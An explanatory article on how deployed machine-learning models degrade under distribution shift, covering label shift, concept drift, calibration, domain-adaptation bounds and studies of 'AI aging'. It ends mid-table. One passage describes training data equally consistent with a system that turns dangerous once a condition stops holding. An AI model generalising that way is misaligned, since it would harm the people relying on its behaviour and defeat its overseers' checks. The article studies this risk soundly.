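# Do deployed machine-learning systems degrade over time? Distribution shift compared with software aging

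## What it means for a trained model to get worse

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, into a prediction. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which range from a few dozen in a simple risk score to many billions in a large language model. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions on a set of examples with the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights bit by bit to reduce the average error. The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training and, if the results are good enough, deploys it, which means putting it to use. Training usually stops there, and the same weights are used for every query until someone replaces them.

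*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trains an image classifier to recognise cats, builds it into a cat door, installs the door in a customer's home and never updates it. If the camera captures an identical picture ten years later, the model will make the same decision, so in that sense it cannot decay. But its performance is an average over the cases it encounters, and these can change if the household gets a kitten, a hedge grows to shade the camera, or a neighbour gets a small ginger dog. The average can then fall even though the model's weights have stayed the same. Degradation means this drop in an unchanged model's performance, measured against its performance when deployed.

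A model's performance may fall without any warning. A conventional program that receives data it cannot handle will often stop with an error message, whereas a classifier returns an answer for almost any input. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) call this a "silent failure" in *dashi*, a paper on software for detecting changes in health data. The model keeps making predictions after the assumptions behind them have stopped holding.

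### How the data can shift

The training distribution is the population of inputs and outcomes that the training examples came from. Distribution shift is any difference between that population and the data a model receives in use. The kinds of shift can be separated using three distributions, where X is the input and Y is the outcome. P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, P(Y) describes how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input.

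Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same (statisticians call an input variable a covariate). It happens, for example, when users of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs start to send cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct labels stay the same. The model can still make more errors, because training estimates P(Y|X) well only where examples were plentiful, and elsewhere the model extrapolates. Even a model that had learned the relation perfectly could score lower if a larger share of the new inputs were ambiguous.

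Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common each outcome is, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when one patient in a thousand has the disease, and still running in January during an outbreak. Many more patients have pneumonia in January, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

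Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same input now calls for a different answer. A model that estimates house prices from floor area, location and number of bedrooms will become inaccurate when market prices change, even if the homes stay the same.

These definitions overlap. As Lipton and colleagues point out, the outbreak also raises the probability of pneumonia given a cough, so label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. The term "concept drift" is most useful for changes in P(Y|X) that a new event rate alone cannot explain. Usage varies, however, and *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to the evolution of data in general. In practice, the shifts tend to occur together. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of suicide-risk models, gives the example of a new standard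 for coding diagnoses, which can change the recorded inputs and the definition of the outcome at the same time.

An operator can often detect covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, without knowing any outcomes. This doesn't work for pure concept drift, because the inputs don't change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures look the same as before, so only the true labels could reveal that the classifier is now always wrong.

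### Ranking cases and estimating risks

"Performance" covers at least two different abilities, and a model can lose one while keeping the other.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the disease.

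AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their level. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If every predicted risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against major surgery.

The gap also occurs in real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on two million patients. Judged by AUROC alone, the worse score, NICE Framingham, was slightly ahead, at 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated.

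### A fall in the event rate, worked through

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the patients who have a disease) and a specificity of 90% (it correctly clears 90% of those who do not). When the hospital deploys it, 10% of patients have the disease. Later the rate falls to 5% but the disease itself looks the same, so the change is pure label shift.

Sensitivity and specificity do not move. Lipton and colleagues prove this in two lines: the model's output depends on the outcome only through the input, so if the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, the outputs for each outcome do too. What does move is the mix of sick and healthy patients, and with it the share of alarms that are correct, which engineers call precision. With event rate π, Bayes' rule gives

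precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

For 10,000 patients the numbers come out as follows.

| | Event rate 10% | Event rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 400 |
| False alarms | 900 | 950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 30% |
| Cases expected from the predicted risks | 1,000 | 844 |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.5% |
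| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With half as many sick patients, the model raises half as many correct alarms and slightly more false ones, because more patients are healthy.

The shift also makes the predicted risks too high. At deployment, a flagged patient had a 47% chance of disease and an unflagged one a 2.4% chance. The model still gives those figures after the shift, when the true ones are 30% and 1.2%. Its predictions add up to 844 cases across all patients, but there are only 500, so the average predicted risk is about 1.7 times too high. The predicted odds (the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease) are too high by a factor of 2.1 for every patient, because the background odds have dropped from 1 to 9 to 1 to 19. The overestimate of average risk is smaller for models that are better at separating the sick from the healthy. It reaches a factor of two only for a model that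 cannot tell patients apart and gives everyone a risk of 10%.

Meanwhile, the ranking is unchanged and plain accuracy has risen by half a point. So the same model has become worse, stayed the same or improved, depending on the measure. For a doctor who has to follow up the alarms, it has become worse. Multiplying all the predicted odds by 9/19 makes the risks correct again without retraining, but only if nothing other than label shift has occurred. This condition can be partly checked. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a real change in AUROC means that something else has shifted too.

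Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested how changes in class frequencies affect neural networks on 30 medical image tasks. They developed the networks on one mix of classes, then resampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the mix moved away from the original. Accuracy differed from its development value by as much as 0.18, while AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, remained a reliable measure of ranking.

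The effect can be large outside a simulation. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested a detector built to find major economic announcements from jumps in stock-index futures, checking its alarms against the official calendar. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all candidates and all alarms were genuine announcements. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of candidates were genuine and 91% of alarms were correct. On ordinary business days in the middle of the month, about 10% of candidates were genuine and 18% of alarms were correct. Someone who had validated the detector on the first two sets would have expected about 95%. The study compared different kinds of days rather than different periods, but a fall in the event rate over the years would reduce the share of correct alarms through the same arithmetic.

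### Model age and the drift matrix

Vela and colleagues define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on then-current data, so retraining resets its age to zero. A model's error can depend on both its age and the calendar date. Suppose a hospital deploys a model in 2018 and its performance drops in the spring of 2020. The model was two years old by then, but there was also a pandemic, and a model trained that January might have performed as badly. A single deployment cannot separate the two effects, because age and date advance together. To separate them, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments, each with a random starting date, a random age and one year of training data. For each deployment, they divided the model's error at that age by its error at the start.

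A temporal drift matrix lays the same information out as a table. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use one row for each training cutoff and one column for each test period. Here is a small invented example, with AUROC in the cells:

| Trained on data through | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | **0.85** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
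| 2021 | – | **0.85** | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2022 | – | – | **0.81** | 0.83 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | **0.85** |

Each row shows one frozen model's scores over the years. The 2020 model starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.79 three years later, a degradation of 0.06. The bold diagonal shows each model's score on held-out cases from the last period it trained on. This is the natural baseline because it shows how well the model performed when new. (The full matrix also fills in the blank cells, which test newer models on older data.) Holzinger and Colletti summarize a matrix by subtracting the average of all the cells to the right of the diagonal from the average of the diagonal.

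Each column also allows an older model to be compared with the one on the diagonal, which was trained through the test year. The 2020 model's score had fallen by 0.07 to 0.78 by 2022, but a model trained through 2022 scored only 0.81 that year. The cases had become harder for both models, and only 0.03 of the loss came from the old model being out of date. In 2023 the old model's score rose slightly to 0.79, but a newly trained model scored 0.85, so the gap doubled to 0.06. Looking only at the 2020 model's row would overstate the effect of its age in 2022 and miss the increase in 2023.

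Xiong and colleagues base their measure of aging on this comparison. They compare each old model with what they call a "newborn" one, trained and validated on data from the same year, and express the loss as a share of the newborn's margin over chance. In the invented table, the 2020 model's loss in 2023 is 0.06 out of 0.35, or 17%. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) plots a similar comparison as two curves, one for a model trained once in January 2012 and one for a model updated every month, and the gap between them widens over time. Comparison with a fresh model is usually the better guide to whether retraining is worthwhile, but it takes more work because someone has to train the fresh models.

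### What is in dispute

Two other kinds of decline lie outside the question. The first is physical wear. A model's weights are numbers in a file, and an exact copy works as well as the original. A camera lens can scratch or cloud over, but that changes the model's inputs, so it counts as covariate shift. The second is the decline that can occur when developers train new models on the output of older ones. It arises in training successive models, so it cannot affect a model that stays unchanged.

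There are three competing views of degradation. The first is that it is normal, because the world keeps changing and a fixed model will fall behind unless someone retrains it. The second is that degradation is limited and depends on the task. On this view, some models get much worse within months while others barely decline over years, so there is no general rate of decay. The third is that learned systems age as software does, because ordinary programs also become less useful as their surroundings change, or falter as errors accumulate during a long run. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents with lasting memory can become less reliable because of the system around the model, even when the model's weights stay the same.

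## The case that degradation is the normal course

One view is that deployed models normally get worse because training reduces a model's error on a set of examples and leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained. After deployment the world changes, so a growing share of inputs resembles few or none of the training examples. The model still returns an answer, often with high confidence and without an error message. Failures therefore become more common without the people who rely on the model noticing anything unusual.

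AI safety researchers have made this argument for at least a decade. Some of its steps are close to certain, and others are guesses about how the world usually behaves.

### From training data to unnoticed failure

Any finite set of examples fits many rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. Suppose a developer trains an AI system only on safe responses, and E holds throughout training. The responses are also all saferous, so the same data fit a system that becomes dangerous when E stops holding. How likely this outcome is depends on the training method, and practical methods tend to favour simpler rules over ones that include an arbitrary condition.

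In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, a talk on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) pointed out that learning theory guarantees a model's accuracy only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs after deployment concentrate in a region that the training data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

The next step in the argument is that the inputs will change. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that change is part of every complex system and that developers cannot anticipate everything during training, so models will have to adapt to an evolving world. They also point out that a self-driving car may meet stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or shown on a panel of lights, and that a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. These examples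 are better evidence that models are unreliable than that they get worse, because such signs already existed when the car was new. A rare case adds to a model's error from the first day, and it causes degradation only if it becomes more common or starts to call for a different answer.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs has been observed in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, reports that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings perform very poorly on noisy speech but often assign high confidence to their mistakes. Some of the researchers had seen this in their own work. It happens because a model learns its confidence during training, which ties that confidence to the error rate on the training examples but not to the error rate on other inputs. The agenda adds that a medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis with such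 high confidence that nobody sends the case to a human for inspection.

The remaining claim is that failure goes unnoticed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that safety checks that depend on trained models, such as asking a vision system whether a route is clear, "may fail silently and unpredictably" when the data change. It also explains why a statistical check may not help. An operator who has no new outcomes can try to estimate current performance from old labelled cases by giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Each old case gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the old frequency of the input and p*(x) is the new one. This method is valid only if the relation of outcome to input has stayed the same, which nobody can test without new outcomes. The estimate also becomes extremely noisy when the two distributions are far apart, so it is least dependable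 after a large shift, when the operator most needs it.

According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 National Academies committee report on systems such as automated vehicles and power grids, methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs work only if the training data vary in all the important ways that new data will. Engineers cannot check this before deployment. The committee expects many safety-critical systems to encounter new kinds of input in use. It recommends an "outer loop" around the model, in which people and software detect new kinds of case, collect data on them and retrain the model.

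Other recent papers make broader claims. *Temporal Generalization* says that degradation on data from after the training period is widespread, even among the large language models of its day. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) says that standard training shapes behaviour fairly reliably on familiar inputs. It adds that models will meet various shifts during their life, and that researchers have repeatedly misjudged how models would generalise. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, says there is a clear consensus that degradation is "expected, common, and potentially harmful".

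Calling degradation "expected" can mean that nobody can rule it out, as in safety engineering, or that it usually happens. The National Academies contrast the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that safety-critical systems commonly have to meet. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers look at the worst case. For a worst-case analysis, the lack of a guarantee is reason enough to plan for degradation, but it doesn't show that most models lose much accuracy in most years.

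The safety paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) accepts that conditions may have changed even when inputs look familiar. It adds that a difference in distribution does not by itself show that a system will fail, because the effect depends on which features changed and how robust the system is. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that the performance of deep neural networks declines only gradually as inputs become less like the training data. If so, a small shift should usually reduce performance only slightly.

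### A ceiling on the error after a shift

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, makes the argument more exact. It concerns classifiers that answer 0 or 1. S, the source, is the training distribution, and T, the target, is the distribution in use. For a classifier h, ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the two. D_S and D_T are the distributions of the inputs, and f_S and f_T are the rules that give the correct answers. The first version of the theorem is

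ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| }.

The first term on the right is the error the model already had. The second measures how much the inputs have changed, and equals twice the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of inputs. The third measures how often the correct answers have changed, averaged over the source or the target inputs, whichever gives the smaller figure. In the course slides *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) labels the counterparts of the second and third terms in a similar bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift", another name for concept drift.

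Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5%. Later, one input in ten is of a kind that never occurred in training, while the rest look as they did before and the correct answers stay the same. The probability of the new kind of input has risen from 0 to 0.1, so the second term is 0.2 and, by the theorem, the error is at most 25%. The actual error is 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 10%) if the classifier gets all the new inputs wrong, but 4.5%, lower than before the shift, if it gets them all right. The bound is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the error has risen or fallen.

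When the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight, the second term is zero, and the third is 1 because the correct answer has changed for every picture. The classifier's error rises from 5% to 95%.

The first version has two practical weaknesses, which Ben-David and colleagues point out. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions about the distributions. It also counts differences between inputs that could never affect a classifier of the type in question. Their second version is limited to a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

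ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. An operator can estimate it without knowing any outcomes. The basic method is to train a classifier to tell old (source) inputs from new (target) ones. The better it does, the further apart the two distributions are.

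The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for the target. If λ is small, the bound depends mainly on the source error and the divergence. After the cat-and-dog swap, λ equals 1, because any classifier that was right about a picture before is wrong about it now, and vice versa. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the target, so an operator who has only the new inputs can measure the divergence but has to assume that λ is small.

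That assumption was reasonable in Ben-David and colleagues' own examples. One example was a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then given to a new user, and people generally agree about what spam is. But λ may grow for a model that stays in use for years, because concept drift can leave no single rule that fits both the old cases and the new.

The sampling term is also large. With m inputs from each period, a class of VC dimension d (a measure of how flexible its classifiers are) and a permitted failure probability of δ, it equals 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). For a linear classifier with nine input variables, d is 10. If δ is 5%, the term adds 57 percentage points to the ceiling with 10,000 inputs from each period, and 7 points with a million. The theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how badly a given model will do.

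The theorem also doesn't involve time. To conclude that failure grows with a model's age, we would also need to know that the distributions keep moving apart and that error rises as they do, and neither follows from the theorem. Winter data differ from summer data, but familiar inputs return the next summer. And as the 4.5% case shows, a model can do better on a distribution that is further away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly finds no general rule that the risk of extreme harms rises steadily with distributional distance. We can only find out whether models usually decline by measuring their performance.

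### The experiment behind the 91% figure

The best-known figure supporting this view comes from Vela and colleagues, who simulated deployments using 32 datasets and reported degradation in 91% of the model-dataset combinations they tested.

| Source of the data | Datasets | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in Basel, 2010–2020 | 2 | Next day's temperature and humidity |
| Outpatient facilities of one hospital | 4 | Delay before a patient's examination |
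| US airports | 15 | Departure delay of flights |
| Companies in the S&P 500 | 11 | Next day's closing share price |

The study tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. The four types were ridge regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients; random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones; and neural networks.

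Vela and colleagues chose datasets and models to resemble a sensible deployment. The datasets had several years of records and no missing data. Each model-dataset pair had to fit well at the time of training, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. They also excluded datasets in which the outcome changed abruptly, since models would be expected to fail there and they wanted to know what happens when the data look stable.

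For each simulated deployment, they compared the model's mean squared error (MSE) at an age of dT days with its error at t₀, the random date on which its training data ended:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

which is 1 if the error is unchanged and 2 if it has doubled. The longest gap was half the length of the dataset. With 20,000 such results they could plot the ratio against the model's age and draw curves for the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile.

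The curves took several shapes. In some pairs the error rose gradually, at most linearly, and sometimes came back down. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for a year before its error jumped, while a ridge regression trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In a third group the median error stayed reasonable but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened, so the typical model still worked, but an operator could be much less sure that a given model would perform like the typical one. Other pairs showed almost no change over several years, including one on patient data with outliers and a downward trend.

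For flight delays and patient delays, the error ratio rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the raw data showed no obvious seasons and the models usually predicted less than an hour ahead. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had a stronger cycle and higher peaks than one trained on a full year. Models with such a cycle do degrade at some ages, but they don't decline steadily, because they can be more accurate at twelve months than at six.

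### Whether aging is separate from drift

Vela and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these results. They call aging "a completely different phenomenon" from data drift. They believe drift can trigger aging but cannot fully explain it, and that the true causes lie in the models. They offer three reasons. Some models remain accurate even though their data drift, and two models can perform very differently on the same data. The simulated deployments also began on random dates, so no single episode in the data should dominate the results.

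For a frozen model, however, the claim cannot be right if "drift" means any change in the distribution. The model's expected squared error is the average of (Y − h(X))² over the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y. Because the function h is fixed, this average stays the same unless the joint distribution changes, and measured error can otherwise vary only by chance. A lasting rise therefore requires some change in the data. The experiment does support the conclusion that the size of the change is a poor guide to how much the error rises, because the rise also depends on the model.

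Slow, steady growth in the outcome being predicted could produce even the late explosions. A linear model can extend the trend beyond the values in its training data. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can never predict anything higher than the highest of them, and some neural networks level off in a similar way. All of these models may work well for a year, but once the outcome rises above its old range, the ones that level off fall a little further behind each month. If the shortfall goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the squared error goes from 1 to 4 to 9, which looks like an explosion on a chart even though the data changed gradually. Vela and colleagues describe the data behind their explosive examples as having "very moderate and predictable growth", and even moderate growth is a shift in the distribution.

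Holzinger and Colletti give a compatible explanation for why some models degrade faster than others. In their tests on photographs and text, the models with the highest accuracy on current data relied on localised, highly informative features. Those features were often the ones that changed most, so these models degraded fastest.

The screening of the datasets doesn't rule out drift either. Vela and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in the outcome, so they could have missed slow ones. They could also have missed concept drift, which need not alter the outcome's overall distribution. Suppose long waits at a clinic occur mainly in the morning one year, when patients arrive in a crowd, and mainly in the afternoon the next, because of a staff shortage. The overall distribution of waiting times could be identical in both years, but a model that had learned to predict long waits in the morning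 would be wrong most of the day.

One of the study's results is weak evidence that such changes took place. Vela and colleagues refitted a ridge regression for patient waiting times on a moving three-month window. The contributions of some features, including patients' average age and gender, changed in size and even in sign from one window to another. They present this as bias that develops as a model ages. But every point on that chart is a newly trained model, so the chart doesn't show how a frozen model behaves over time. The more natural reading is that the relation between these features and waiting time was itself unstable, although coefficients fitted to three months of data can also vary by chance.

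The random starting dates only partly separate a model's age from the calendar date. They keep a single event, such as a strike or a storm, from looking like an effect of age, but they don't remove a trend, because each model's later test always comes after its training. For example, if a share price doubles and the typical error stays at 1% of the price, the error in dollars doubles and the squared error quadruples. E_rel would then be 4, even though a model trained the day before the test would do no better. Only a comparison with freshly trained models could rule this out. Vela and colleagues report no such comparison, and if the stock models predicted prices in dollars, the problem could affect 11 of the 32 datasets.

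Later writers have adopted the term "AI aging" without the theory behind it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of degradation in medical AI, uses it for decline caused by shifts in the underlying data distribution, an explanation that Vela and colleagues considered insufficient.

### What the 91% counts

The 91% figure corresponds to 116 or 117 of the 128 pairs. Vela and colleagues never define what qualifies a pair as degraded. They don't give a minimum rise in error or the age at which they checked for it, and they don't say whether the median error had to rise or whether a rise in the 75th percentile alone was enough. In a separate analysis of two sample datasets, they count a model as accurate while E_rel is below 2, but they don't apply this threshold to the 128 pairs. It is therefore unclear whether the 91% includes pairs whose median error rose by only a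 few per cent.

How much a doubled error matters depends on how accurate the model was at the start. If the variation in the outcome stays the same, a model that starts with an R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of that variation unexplained, and doubling its squared error lowers the R² to 0.8. Many users would hardly notice. A model that starts at 0.7 would fall to 0.4 and might no longer be worth using.

The study kept only pairs with a good initial fit, which was reasonable because few people deploy a model that doesn't work. But this raises the expected rate of decline, because it excludes models with little predictive power to lose. If some pairs met the standard partly by luck, their later errors would also tend to look worse even without any shift.

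Many of the 128 pairs are not independent of one another. A winter storm or an air-traffic problem can delay flights at many of the 15 airports at once, and the 11 share prices rise and fall with the same market. The airports and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and therefore 104 of the 128 pairs, or 81%. If all of those pairs degraded, only about half of the other 24 would need to degrade for the total to reach 91%. The study does not break the figure down by industry, so it is unclear whether the hospital and weather models did much better. Every task also involved forecasting a number from tables of records, so the experiment did not include image classifiers, language models or models that sort people into groups by risk.

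People often omit these limits when they repeat the number. *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*, a popular summary of the study in Towards Data Science, has a title that presents a share of 128 related pairs as a share of all machine-learning models. The individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentage. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can work for a year and then fail quickly, or that two models can diverge in performance on the same data, but estimating how often this happens requires a broad and independent sample.

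The experiment appears to have no published replication or rebuttal. A useful replication would define degradation in advance, report results for each data source separately, and train a new model for every test date.

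## The case that degradation is limited and depends on the task

Vela and colleagues did not report comparing their old models with freshly trained ones, but several later studies have made this comparison. People who doubt that decline is the rule cite these studies to argue that some models lose most of their value within a year while others lose little in a decade, and that some of the apparent decline occurs because later cases are harder for any model. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, call degradation "a potential risk rather than a universal or inevitable event" and add that the 91% figure from Vela and colleagues does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

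A frozen model can only get worse if its data change, so it may degrade little when the outcome depends on something stable, such as the laws of physics. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) trained climate emulators, fast models that imitate large climate simulations, on data from 1850 to 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 to 2023. Errors for precipitation rose in every type of model, but by at most 5.2%. For temperature, most models did slightly better on the later years. The exception was ClimaX, a large pretrained model, whose error rose by 4.8% on one simulation and 2.6% on another, although it still had the lowest error of any model.

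Computing workloads are less regular than the climate, but forecasts of them don't steadily get worse either. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use in 16 series of measurements and found no gradual degradation across them. The error on some machines jumped for a few weeks, and on one it fell again once usage resembled the training data.

At the other extreme, *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Random ranking would score 0.5, which suggests that some signs of an engaging question had become signs of an unengaging one.

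### Portraits, reviews and research papers

Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices for three tasks. The first was to classify the sex of students in 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The second was to predict the star ratings of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 using only their text. The third was to sort research papers from the preprint server arXiv, submitted between 2000 and 2025, into seven subject categories. For each cutoff date, they trained the models on all the data up to that date except the 30% they held back for testing. They built a matrix for each of about 20 models per task and averaged the results over three to five runs.

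Some of the models were networks trained from scratch on the portraits. Others were pretrained encoders, which are networks already trained on a large general collection of images or text. Holzinger and Colletti froze the encoders' weights and trained only a small final layer for the new task.

| Task and model | Score when new | Average score on later periods | Points lost | Share of margin over chance lost |
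|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Portraits, smallest simple network | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| Portraits, most accurate frozen encoder | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| Portraits, steadiest frozen encoder | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |
| Papers, a typical model | 98.1 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Papers, the model that lost most | 91.7 | 84.4 | 7.3 | 18% |

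The scores are percentage accuracy for the portraits and AUROC multiplied by 100 for the papers. Random guessing scores about 50 on both, so the last column shows the points lost as a share of the starting score's margin above 50.

The frozen encoders lost 8 to 10 points of accuracy on the portraits, while the convolutional networks and their close relatives, residual networks, lost 12 to 14. But the encoders started with a smaller margin over chance, and eight of the nine lost a larger share of their margin than any convolutional or residual network did. The large convolutional network was still more accurate on later portraits than every frozen encoder, so it would have been a better choice for long use.

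On the research papers, most models lost only about 3 points. That is a small share of the margin, but the proportion of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 2% to 5%. The test was also easier than a real deployment because most of the models were built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so even a classifier with a cutoff in 2000 used word representations learned from much later text. On the Amazon reviews, the average squared error, with each star rating weighted equally, rose by 5% to 18%.

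The portrait averages combine very different results from different training cutoffs. Models trained through 1944 lost heavily, and the frozen encoders lost the most, an average of 21 points compared with 17 for the convolutional networks. In every model family, models trained through 1978 did better on later portraits than on portraits from 1978. So the headline result that frozen encoders degrade more slowly does not hold at every cutoff.

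The averaging method also exaggerates the decline. Models with early training cutoffs can be tested on more later years, so the earlier half of the 104 cutoffs supplies about three-quarters of the scores for later periods but only half of the scores for new models. The earliest models were trained on few portraits and performed close to chance, so they lower the later average more than the starting one. The average would therefore fall over time even if no model had become worse.

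### Why accurate models may lose more

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the steeper losses to the accurate models' reliance on localised features that soon go out of date. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network, treats a portrait as a list of pixel values, whereas a convolutional network applies small filters across the image and can pick out local details wherever they appear. When they extended the training period from 1950 to 1970, the parts of the image that most affected the convolutional network's output narrowed from areas scattered across the cheeks and mouth to two small spots at the eyes. Changes in hairstyle, clothing and image quality can alter such details.

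The text tasks fit this account. On the reviews, recurrent networks, which process words in order, had some of the lowest errors when new but degraded the most. Networks that ignored word order started with higher errors and degraded less. On the papers, no type of network trained for the task had much of an advantage when new, and none degraded much faster than the others.

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) found a similar pattern in some cancer registries. For colon and lung cancer, gradient boosting and neural networks beat logistic regression when the training data were less than about four years old, but fell behind once the data were older. For breast cancer and organ transplants, gradient boosting stayed ahead throughout.

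Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that model size confounds this explanation. The simple network that lost only 7.1 points had 98,000 weights. A simple network with 2.1 million weights lost 12.2 points, close to the 13.7 lost by a convolutional network of the same size. The gap between simple and convolutional networks was therefore 1.5 points at this size, compared with 5.2 among the smallest networks. The type of network may still matter, but the study can't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

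Pretraining can also help by supplying general knowledge that a small training set lacks. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) tested models on four tasks whose correct answers do not depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, judging the sentiment of reviews and sorting news articles. Networks that started from random word representations deteriorated sharply. Those that started from pretrained representations and were then trained further on each task did not deteriorate on every task.

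Even so, training on newer data improved results on all four tasks. A model can therefore keep its original score and still be worse than its replacement. Agarwal and Nenkova call a fall in a model's score over time "temporal model deterioration" and the improvement from newer training data "temporal domain adaptation". They point out that many earlier studies had measured only the second. Those studies tested models of different ages on a single final year, so they could not show whether any one model's score fell.

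### Separating an outdated model from a harder test

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn the comparison with a fresh model into a ratio. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained in period t, then

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ).

The denominator is the accuracy of a model trained on the test period itself. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so a 1 means that the old model does at least as well as the fresh one. Their "stability horizon" is the largest age at which the ratio still meets a chosen threshold. Here is an invented example for a model trained in 2020.

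| Test year | 2020 model | Fresh model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 2021 | 84% | 86% | 0.98 |
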